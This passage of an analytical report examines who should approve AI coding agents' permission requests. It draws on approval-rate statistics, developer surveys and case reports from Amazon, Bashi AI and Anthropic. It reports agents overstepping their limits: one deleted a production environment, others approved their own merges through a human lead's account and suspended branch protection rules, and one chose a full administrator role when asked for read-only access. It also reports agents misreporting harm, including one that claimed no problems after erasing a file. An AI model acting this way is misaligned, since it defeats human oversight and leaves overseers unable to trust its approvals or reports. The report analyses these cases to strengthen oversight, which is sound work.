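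Both figures are weaker evidence against the boards than they appear. Major changes are more complex, so they would probably fail more often under any form of approval. About 96% of major changes caused no incident, so a high approval rate is not surprising. The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend, because they approved every change that later failed and prevented no failures by rejecting changes. They may still have helped by postponing changes or asking for better plans. The FCA suggests that many boards work more like "flight control", coordinating changes instead of testing whether they are safe.

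Firms shorten some of the usual approval steps for emergency changes. About 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the overall rate. This doesn't show that approval is pointless, because an incident is often already open when an emergency change begins, and any new damage may be recorded under that incident. The figure is still some reassurance for a team that wants emergency access with a review afterwards.

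The FCA's data also contain evidence for formal control. Firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. This could reflect experience or stability more than the arrangements themselves, and governance covers much more than board approval. Firms with fewer incidents also drew on a wider range of technical and business knowledge when assessing changes. In the FCA's workshops, firms stressed that both technical and business specialists should review changes.

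### What the second person knows

Groll describes a case in which the outcome depended on what each approver knew. Two employees had left the company during the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their permissions for removal. A system administrator, who was responsible for four other permissions held by the two employees, probably understood the systems better than the manager did, but had not heard that they had left and kept all four.

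The case also shows why no single approver is best for every request. A team lead may know, for instance, that the person who asked for a role has moved to another project. DORA similarly criticizes central boards because their members may be too far removed from a change to understand its effects.

The field evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that approvers need their own information. The case for independence is weaker than people often assume, and still rests mainly on theory and on laboratory experiments with pairs. Westbrook and colleagues found no clear benefit from second checks, but almost all of those checks were primed. Only 36 were independent, which is too few to show that independent checks work better.

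With little effort, a team can have the approver look up one relevant fact that the developer did not supply. If the agent requests an administrator role, a security owner could check the cloud provider's list of permissions, and a team lead could check the release calendar. Recording that fact would be more useful than filling in a general comments box, because an auditor could later verify it and would reject a meaningless entry such as a row of question marks.

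### How many requests a security owner can answer

Independent checks take time, and requests may have to queue for them. DORA advises organisations to measure how long changes wait for outside approval, but its guidance gives no typical figure. A team can estimate the wait from how many requests it gets and how long each review takes.

The nurses' double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for 1,000 doses. Reviews of agent requests might take more or less time. If they also took 6.4 minutes each, and 100 developers each sent ten requests a day to a security team, the team would need at least 14 people reviewing requests for a full eight-hour day.

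One person could answer at most 75 requests in that time, and the wait would become long well before that limit. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = s × u / (1 − u)

Here, s is the average review time and u is the share of the day that the reviewer spends on reviews. The formula assumes that the queue has reached a steady state and that the reviewer has no other work.

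| Requests in an eight-hour day | Share of the day spent on reviews | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | about 50% | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 67% | 13 minutes |
| 60 | 80% | 26 minutes |
| 68 | about 90% | 1 hour |
| 71 | about 95% | 2 hours |

Going from 60 requests a day to 71 adds less than a fifth to the workload but makes the wait almost five times as long. A security owner therefore needs spare time to answer quickly, though a manager who wants every hour filled may consider that wasteful. If only one in 20 requests from those 100 developers needed security review, one person would receive 50 a day and could start each one after about 13 minutes. Meetings, holidays and requests sent at night would lengthen the wait.

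Long waits also encourage people to avoid the process, and a security owner may not notice. *How users bypass access control* examined the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company, including what they said they did when authorisation failed them. The researchers note that the people who make security decisions often don't see such problems or their consequences. A short queue could mean that the security owner is fast enough, or that developers have stopped asking. The team can tell the difference only by comparing the requests with what the agents did.

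DORA recommends building security controls into the platform and development tools instead of reviewing them by hand for each release. For the billing team, a security owner could define a narrow cloud role that can repair migrations but cannot delete backups or change other people's permissions. The security owner would review that role once, and later requests for it could skip the queue.

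## Logs and surveys of developers approving their own agents' requests

There is direct evidence on developers approving their own agents' requests, whereas most of the evidence on second approvers comes from other kinds of work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on requests from their coding agents, and researchers have surveyed developers about how they answer them. Logs record what a developer clicked but not whether they read the prompt, and surveys record only what developers believe they do.

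### What a 97% approval rate means

In its first account of auto mode in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain in either account how it counted prompts, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. It takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful, and each refuses 30. One refuses the harmful request and 29 safe ones, while the other refuses 30 safe requests and approves the harmful one. Both approve 97% of requests. The rate could also rise because the agent makes fewer bad requests.

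OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a larger share than Claude Code's users do, yet it stopped at least 90% of the harmful cases in each of OpenAI's tests. A high approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that users are careless. The reason to suspect carelessness is that the 1,053 testers in the study approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, not much below the rate at which users approve prompts in general.

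Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, in which the agent describes the work it intends to do, and reject 39% of them. This suggests that developers pay attention when asked about the direction of the work. It doesn't show that they notice more dangers in plans, since they can also reject a plan because its approach is clumsy.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 users of coding agents conducted in August and September 2026. Sixty-five percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer, but the answers fit the idea that developers are better at judging whether an action serves the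 task than what else it might do. The billing developer would therefore have the best chance of questioning the administrator role if a plan mentioned it before the repair began.

Developers can also settle questions of intent that an automated reviewer gets wrong. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. Employees had refused some of these, and others came to light afterwards. An early version of the automated reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. The developer would know whether they had meant that, but a lead or security owner would have to ask.

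### Approvals that prevent later prompts

An approval rate covers only the prompts that appear, and many users have set up Claude Code to show them fewer prompts. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026.

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users with a hand-written standing rule for shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% of users |
| Users who have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
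| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% of sessions |

It is sensible for a developer to choose "don't ask again" for the project's test command, since this gives the agent very little extra access. But many of the hand-written rules are far broader. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command for an interpreter such as `python`, which has almost the same effect. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, about half of active users have such a broad rule. If they cover only users with a rule, the share is about a quarter.

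Broad rules make the approval rate misleading. If a developer approves 97 of 100 prompts, and one of those approvals creates a rule that covers 400 later commands, the log shows a 97% approval rate. But the agent has carried out 497 of 500 actions, or 99.4%, and the developer has seen only 100 of the 500.

Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they take effect again when the developer changes mode. A billing developer who leaves auto mode to get past one block would also reactivate an old rule covering every `python` command. A security owner who relies on auto mode should also have such rules deleted.

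Developers also leave more decisions to the agent as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent slightly more often, according to The Decoder. Some may be watching the agent work instead of approving each step. Watching can catch a mistaken approach, but a command that deletes a backup may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

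### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes under manual approval and the automated reviewer. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session for harm from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

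Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind there were or how many it had flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 of each kind, and six in each group contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. This could happen if, for example, blocked attempts made the systems more likely to flag a session.

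Developers had also chosen the mode themselves, because the automated reviewer was still optional. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally would have put the work most likely to cause severe harm in the manual group. Session length could bias the comparison the other way, because auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption and so may have given it more opportunities to do damage.

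Some of the harmful actions counted in the 6.3% may have run without a developer approving them at a prompt. About half of command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands, and an action that matched one could have run without a request for approval. The figure therefore describes manual approval with all the shortcuts that developers add to it. It is relevant to a team choosing a default mode, but it is weak evidence of how well developers judge the requests they see.

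### Twelve hours of requests

Even a careful developer has limited time to review each request. Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 of which reached the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The table shows how long a person would need to answer these requests at three speeds. Eight seconds is roughly how long students spent on each permission in the access-review experiment, and 6.4 minutes is how long nurses took for a double-check.

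| Requests that a person answers | Number | At 8 seconds each | At 1 minute each | At 6.4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that reach the edge of the sandbox | 720 | 1.6 hours | 12 hours | 77 hours |
| Those the automated reviewer denies | 7 | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Those Codex cannot resolve after a denial | 3 | 24 seconds | 3 minutes | 19 minutes |

OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and does not say how many developers or days it covers, so twelve hours might be a small part of a large team's week or too much for one developer to handle in a day. Either way, a person who answered every request would spend nearly all of that time on ones the automated reviewer would have approved. A developer with that load might start answering in a few seconds or write a rule for `python`.

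Sending only the denials to a lead or a security owner would take very little of their time, but that person couldn't catch a harmful request among the 713 that went through. Denials could also affect many sessions even if they are a small share of actions. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one denial, and a lead who had to answer every denial would be involved in all of those sessions.

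The number of prompts also depends on the product. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gave several agents 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, and counted how often each needed a response from the user. Codex needed an average of 0.4 responses per task, Claude Code 0.9, GitHub Copilot 1.3 and Google's Gemini 2.2. The test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so someone who answered each prompt separately might see more. A team can therefore considerably reduce the number of prompts through its choice of agent and sandbox settings before it adds another person.

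### What reports of damaged files show

For the same paper, Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and then checked its work.

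They judged that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Six cases involved both problems.

Changing the approver alone would not have solved either problem. A lead cannot stop an action that never produces a prompt, so the team would first have to prevent developers from switching prompts off. A lead would also see the same uninformative prompts as the developer. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code the script contains. In another case, Codex asked to run a dense shell script with its own error checks to replace one word in a file. An approver would have to open the script or see which files the command would change. A security owner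 might be more likely to do that, but only if the request comes with access to the files.

The agent's own account of its work is unreliable. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one, an agent reported no problems just after it erased a file. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover the data.

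These figures cannot give a miss rate for developers, because people publish reports when something goes wrong and have little reason to write about refusing a dangerous command. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issues, which probably overrepresent people willing to file a detailed complaint. Causes also overlap. Weaknesses in the products' safeguards contributed to 218 cases and model errors to 168, so better approval would have been only one way to prevent many of them.

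Zhong and colleagues propose reviewing the effects of commands instead of their text. Their experimental filesystem, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks where an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the task, so the user would have had to reject the changes. No users took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the damage. YoloFS also covers only files, so it could not reverse a change to the billing team's live database or recall a leaked password.

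### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how developers answer these prompts. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August and a later survey of 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The categories in the table overlap.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
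| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access, meaning full control of a computer | 56.1% |

These developers say they relax when the agent only reads files or works in an isolated environment, and become stricter when an action could be hard to undo or does not fit the task. This is a reasonable way to divide their attention. If they really work like this, self-approval would be adequate for most requests, and a team would need another approver mainly for the few with serious consequences.

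The logs don't directly contradict this account, since a developer who reads every prompt can still approve 97% of them. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's figures show how long users look at a prompt before answering, which would be a better test. The study of 1,053 testers is harder to reconcile with the account. If 47.7% of people read prompts carefully, and careful readers notice an obviously dangerous command, about half of the testers should have caught it, but only 13.6% did. The two samples may differ, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read, or read a command without understanding it.

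Standing rules can also undermine limits that developers intend to keep. A developer who would never approve a request for sensitive data may have created a rule months earlier allowing every `python` command, and that rule could let a script read passwords without a request. More than two-fifths of the respondents did not rule out granting root access, and the administrator role in the migration is the cloud counterpart of root access. A team that wants such requests refused should therefore not leave the decision to each developer's habits.

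Time pressure weakens these habits further. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they would not read anything if they had three hours left to deliver something. The billing team's repair is the kind of work that creates this pressure, because the database stays half changed until the repair is finished.

Refusing a request may not be enough either. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. An agent may legitimately find a safer method, but the approver can confirm this only by seeing what it did next. Developers can watch the session, but a team lead who answers from a chat window usually can't see what happened unless the team also sends them the result.

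### Who is careful, and with what

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Developers are more likely to give an unflattering answer to this question than to one about whether they read carefully. For at least one type of action, 64% said they often approved without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving familiar, low-risk actions quickly can be reasonable, and the researchers treat these answers as habits, not mistakes.

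In this survey, 61% of the people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so a team may not be able to identify good approvers by how carefully they review code.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because people who give agents more freedom may also run into more problems. But it gives a team little reason to expect that a talk about past incidents will make self-approval safe.

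The survey also suggests that how much protection self-approval gives depends heavily on who runs the agent. Developers rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes individual choices about particular activities and measurement error. Two members of the billing team might therefore treat the same request very differently, even if both consider themselves careful. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on which actions can go ahead, which need approval and who checks their effects.

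Both surveys have weaknesses. People with strong views about agents may have been more likely to take part, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, very fast and suspicious ones. Neither study observed its participants at work.

### Who they think should decide

None of these surveys asked developers, team leads or security owners which of them should answer an agent's request. In Wu and colleagues' survey, which asked related questions, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes. Only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code. These answers seem to show some support for involving a second person when the stakes are high, but they do not show whether that person should be a colleague, a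 lead or someone from security.

Black Duck's *The State of AI-Powered Software Development* reports that 56% of teams wanted a dedicated AI security agent to evaluate AI-written code, and 84% wanted to keep a human involved. The survey covered 831 software engineers and operations specialists in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*. Respondents were considering finished code rather than live commands, and the human could be the developer who requested the code. Black Duck sells security tools, so it has an interest in the finding that teams want a security agent.

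Many organisations appear not to have settled who should approve agents' requests. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a survey in which security, development, engineering and IT teams shared responsibility for how agents log in and reach company systems. In 31% of the organisations, agents could work under a human user's identity, which makes it hard to tell later whether a person or an agent approved something. A record of agents' actions would help, and 57.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted one, but only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

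Security staff often lack this information too. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta sells products that manage such access, but if its figures are roughly right, many security owners would first have to find out which roles their company's agents already hold. Otherwise, a security owner asked about the billing agent's administrator role could not tell whether it was unusual or already held by half the company's agents.

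## Case reports: Amazon's Kiro outage and Bashi AI's approvals

Some companies have had trouble because they hadn't decided who approves an agent's work. At Amazon, a coding agent reportedly deleted part of a live service. At Bashi AI, agents submitted approvals in the technical lead's name. Anthropic has also described an agent that tried to get an administrator role similar to the one in the billing team's migration.

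Missing approval, excessive privilege and an unclear approver are different faults. An approval may be missing because nobody had to give one. An agent has excessive privilege when it has more power than its task needs. The approver is unclear when the record doesn't show who made the decision. Adding a second approver directly addresses only missing approval.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had played a part. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these people said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment",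 and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

In a rebuttal on 20 February, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it.

| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied this |
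| Why was it able to? | AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Did a second person have to approve? | No, although AWS would normally require it | Did not say, but made peer review mandatory afterwards |
| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | None that affected AWS |

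The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests. Both describe excessive privilege, because a role that is too broad for an engineer is also too broad for an agent that inherits the engineer's permissions. They differ mainly over whether to blame the tool. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

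Neither side has explained whether the engineer approved the deletion. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. The engineer may have approved the deletion at a prompt or changed the settings so that no prompt appeared. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, which fits changed settings better. A careless approval at a prompt would be a failure of self-approval, but the engineer may never have seen a prompt, so the outage is weak evidence of how well developers judge requests.

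Amazon's account of the second event changed. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* quotes Amazon's original reply to the newspaper: "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error". In the rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Too little is public about the event to draw any lesson on approvals.

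### What peer review for production access leaves open

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The review is a form of lead approval, since a colleague rather than a security owner gives it. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

Amazon also did not say what the peer reviews. If the peer approves only the engineer's access, a colleague would probably have granted it for a fix to Cost Explorer without learning of the deletion, which the agent chose later. If the peer has to approve each change, the colleague would have seen the deletion and could have asked whether the repair required it.

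The rule's effect also depends on how long the access lasts and whether engineers can skip the review in an emergency. Amazon didn't publish either detail, or any figures on refusals or waiting times. Its decision shows that a large cloud provider considered a second person worth the extra effort for production access, at least after an outage, but it doesn't show that the second person catches mistakes.

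### The reported sign-off by senior engineers

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business would tighten its rules by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The report followed a week of four high-severity incidents on the company's shopping website, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

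On 11 March, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Teams therefore shouldn't cite the senior sign-off as established Amazon policy.

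Other reports describe a rule based on the system being changed, not the tool used. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also calls the measures temporary. If these reports are right, Amazon's denial could still be accurate, because the rule applied to everyone who changed a critical system, whether or not they used AI.

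A rule based on which system is being changed also seems better than one based on whether AI was used. A rule for AI-assisted changes works only if engineers declare that they used AI, and it would not have covered the wiki incident if, as Amazon says, AI wrote none of the code. A rule for critical systems could have brought in a second person, if the engineer's action counted as a change. That person would still have needed to know that the wiki was out of date. A senior engineer on the same system might have known this, but a security owner probably would not have.

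### 263 merges that followed the rule

Bashi AI already had a rule requiring a second approver, and from October 2026 GitHub enforced it on every merge into the main branch. The company builds software that reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. Its engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers.

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and none had its own GitHub identity. Some wrote code, one ran the merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and approved them through Manji's account. For the audit, Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of these sessions. The audit covered all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October. Manji linked 657 of them (83.6%) to agents, by explicit markers or by inference.

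The audit checked whether, before each merge, someone other than the author had approved the exact version merged and the required automated tests had passed on that version. The table excludes routine updates by a dependency bot.

| Period in 2026 | Merges that met both conditions |
|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 103 of 391 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 41 of 59 (69%) |
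| Enforced period, 3 to 16 October, main branch only | 263 of 263 (100%) |

Of the 263 merges in the last row, 71 (27%) had no approval except one that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account, so the row makes the control look more reliable than it was. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers of an agent's work. GitHub's record showed two people for these merges, so it didn't reveal that an agent had helped write the change and an agent had submitted the approval.

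From 28 September to 16 October, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted each approval. Most of them went through a script that approved a change only if all its automated checks had passed. The script itself could add little protection, because the rule already required the main tests to pass. Any further protection had to come from the session's own review or from Manji.

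### Why nobody can tell who decided

Some of the 86 approvals relayed a decision Manji had made. For others, Manji left the decision to a session instructed to look for faults. Manji kept no record of which were which, and GitHub records both kinds the same way. The 71 merges may include some that Manji considered carefully and some that no person considered. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

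This is a problem of unclear identity, and it defeats the purpose of requiring a lead's approval. Manji expects that an auditor would read the 71 approvals as the technical lead's decisions, and proposes disclosing how the sessions submitted them.

The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, and Manji's sessions had opened 185 of those pull requests. Agents may have helped with these approvals too. One engineer reported using agents that read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the findings, reads the draft and personally decides whether to post it. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and could not confirm this.

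Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested the change against something outside it. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed. The other mentioned trying inputs at the edge of what the program should accept (boundary values). Re-reading the change on its own added little. This is anecdotal, since there were only two respondents and both report to Manji, but it agrees with the field evidence that approvers need information of their own.

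The audit is a case study of one small firm by its technical lead, who directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with AI assistance. The enforced period lasted only two weeks, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The central finding is still fairly robust. Manji hand-checked 15 of the matches between a session's command and an approval on GitHub, and all 15 were correct. The finding also reflects badly on its author, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it. How common the problem is elsewhere is unknown.

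### Access to the rule itself

Manji's account could also change the approval rule, so any session using it could too. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests together with its helpers, and then restored it. Over the following week, agents briefly suspended the rule for further merges, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, although the transcripts would not include changes made on GitHub's website.

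This is a serious case of excessive privilege, because a session that can suspend the rule doesn't need anybody's approval. Manji found no suspensions after 3 October, but the sessions could still suspend the rule, so the perfect record of the last two weeks depended partly on their not doing so.

Written instructions were not enough to prevent such actions. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. Of 45 standing corrections that the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text, 7 had partial technical enforcement and 3 had full enforcement.

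### Yes, on one condition

On 16 October, just after the period the audit covers, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals. A person or an agent session then merged both through Manji's account without the fix, and the engineer later had to submit the fix for one of them as a separate pull request.

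GitHub counts an approval even if the reviewer attaches conditions in a comment. The same could happen in the migration if the lead replied in chat, "Yes, but only with permission to change the invoice table." Unless somebody turns that condition into a narrower role, the agent gets either the full administrator role or nothing. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge. The equivalent for an escalation request is to refuse it and have the agent submit a narrower one.

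An approval also loses its meaning if what was approved changes afterwards. On Bashi AI's protected branches, GitHub withdrew 106 approvals between 28 September and 16 October because the code had changed, in some cases only through a routine update. It did not do this on the team's working branches, where an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds on 14 October, six of them on approvals of earlier versions. The team's rule didn't cover those branches, and the combined change needed a fresh approval before it reached the main branch. But an auditor who counted approvals without checking which versions they covered would have misread the history.

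### Manji's remedies

Manji recommends giving each agent role its own identity, reserving approval for people and preventing agents from changing the protection settings. These measures only work together. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review, so a separate identity alone would not stop an agent from approving. The team must therefore list the people whose approvals count and configure GitHub to ignore all other approvals. Agents could still comment and merge a change once a listed person had approved it.

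Approvers also have to record their decisions through a channel the agent cannot use. If an agent writes "approved by the lead" in a log, the entry is only the agent's own claim. An approval from an account that no agent can access is much better evidence, although it cannot show how carefully the person looked. Manji suggests that teams also occasionally ask reviewers what they read and what they leave to automated checks.

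These remedies would take some of the lead's time. The 71 merges came to about seven per working day. At five minutes each, the approvals would have taken Manji around 35 minutes a day. At half an hour each, they would have taken more than three and a half hours. The two engineers could share the work by reviewing each other's changes, but the median was already 6.5 approvals on days when an engineer's account gave any. A team that reserves approval for people may therefore have to merge less, or require approval for fewer changes, if it wants each approval to be a considered decision.

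Bashi AI had not tested these measures when Manji wrote the paper. Three days after the cutoff, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to have separate identities and a human approval requirement in place before the audit.

### Anthropic's billing role

The incident at Anthropic is the closest of the three to the billing team's request. An agent told to set up read-only billing access chose a full administrator role. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer stopped the action because the role would have granted more access than requested. In this and two other incidents that Anthropic describes, the agent then found a safer way to continue or checked with the user.

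An approver can notice this mismatch only if they know both what the user asked for and what the role permits. A developer or a security owner may know only one of these. The automated reviewer had the user's request in the session and evidently identified the role as too broad.

Anthropic's account is one short paragraph in an announcement promoting the reviewer. It doesn't give a date, name the role or say whose credentials the agent was using. It lists successes, so it can't show how often the reviewer misses a similar request. The incident still shows that an agent can ask for far too much power even when nobody is attacking it and the user's instruction is narrow.

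The agent's credentials are an important omission. If they could grant full control of the account, the agent already had more power than it needed to set up read-only billing access. An agent whose credentials allowed it to assign only billing roles could not have assigned the administrator role, whether or not the reviewer noticed that role in the request.

### What another approver could have changed

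| Case | Missing approval | Excessive privilege | Unclear identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Cost Explorer | Reportedly, no second person had to agree | Yes, by both accounts | The agent reportedly shared the operator's permissions, but Amazon hasn't published its logs |
| Bashi AI | Unknown for 71 merges, because no record shows who decided | Yes, because agents could suspend the approval rule | Yes, because agents and the lead used the same account |
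| Anthropic, billing role | No, the automated reviewer stopped the action | Yes, in the role the agent chose and possibly in its own credentials | Anthropic does not say whose credentials the agent used |

A second approver might have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, but only if they had seen the deletion command itself. A role with narrower permissions would have been more reliable because it doesn't depend on a busy colleague noticing the deletion. If the engineer's work required permission to delete an environment, the role couldn't have been narrowed, and the remaining safeguard would have been a second person's review of the command.

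At Bashi AI, requiring another approval would have achieved little if agents could also submit it through a person's account. The team first has to separate the agents' identities from people's, and then it can find out whether its lead has time to review the changes. Moving the approval to a security owner would not help either if that person also let agents use their account.

In Anthropic's case, the developer who asked for read-only access might have refused the administrator role, and a security owner would have been even more likely to recognise it. But the automated reviewer stopped it without making anyone wait. A person's approval would have been most useful if the task had needed administrative control. Someone would then have had to decide whether to accept the risk, because a mismatch between the request and the role would no longer have been a reason to refuse.

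## An approval flow for a team, worked through

Suppose the billing team has eight developers and a lead, and shares one security owner with nine other teams of the same size. Each developer's coding agent has its own identity and works in a sandbox, with an automated reviewer turned on. The team wants rules that would have handled the half-finished migration safely without slowing routine work.

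### Sorting requests by consequence

The automated reviewer can decide a request if the team can undo the action, the action affects only the developer's machine, the approval covers only that one action, and the effects stay inside the team's own systems. Otherwise, a person should decide.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, sorts actions in a similar way. Reading files and making local edits are automatic. A shared but reversible step, such as opening a draft pull request, only triggers a notification. A deployment or an email needs a person to approve the exact action. Deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

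Changes to the controls need stricter treatment than these questions suggest, even when a developer can reverse them in a minute, as with turning off logging. In *Design for Least Privilege*, which describes Google's practice, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues give an example classification that rates the power to bypass normal controls as high risk, even for public data. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a research platform that takes a similar approach. Its agents can edit the user's project directories freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

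Here is one way to assign the five kinds of request.

| Request | Approver | Time limit for an answer | Duration of the grant | Fallback | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
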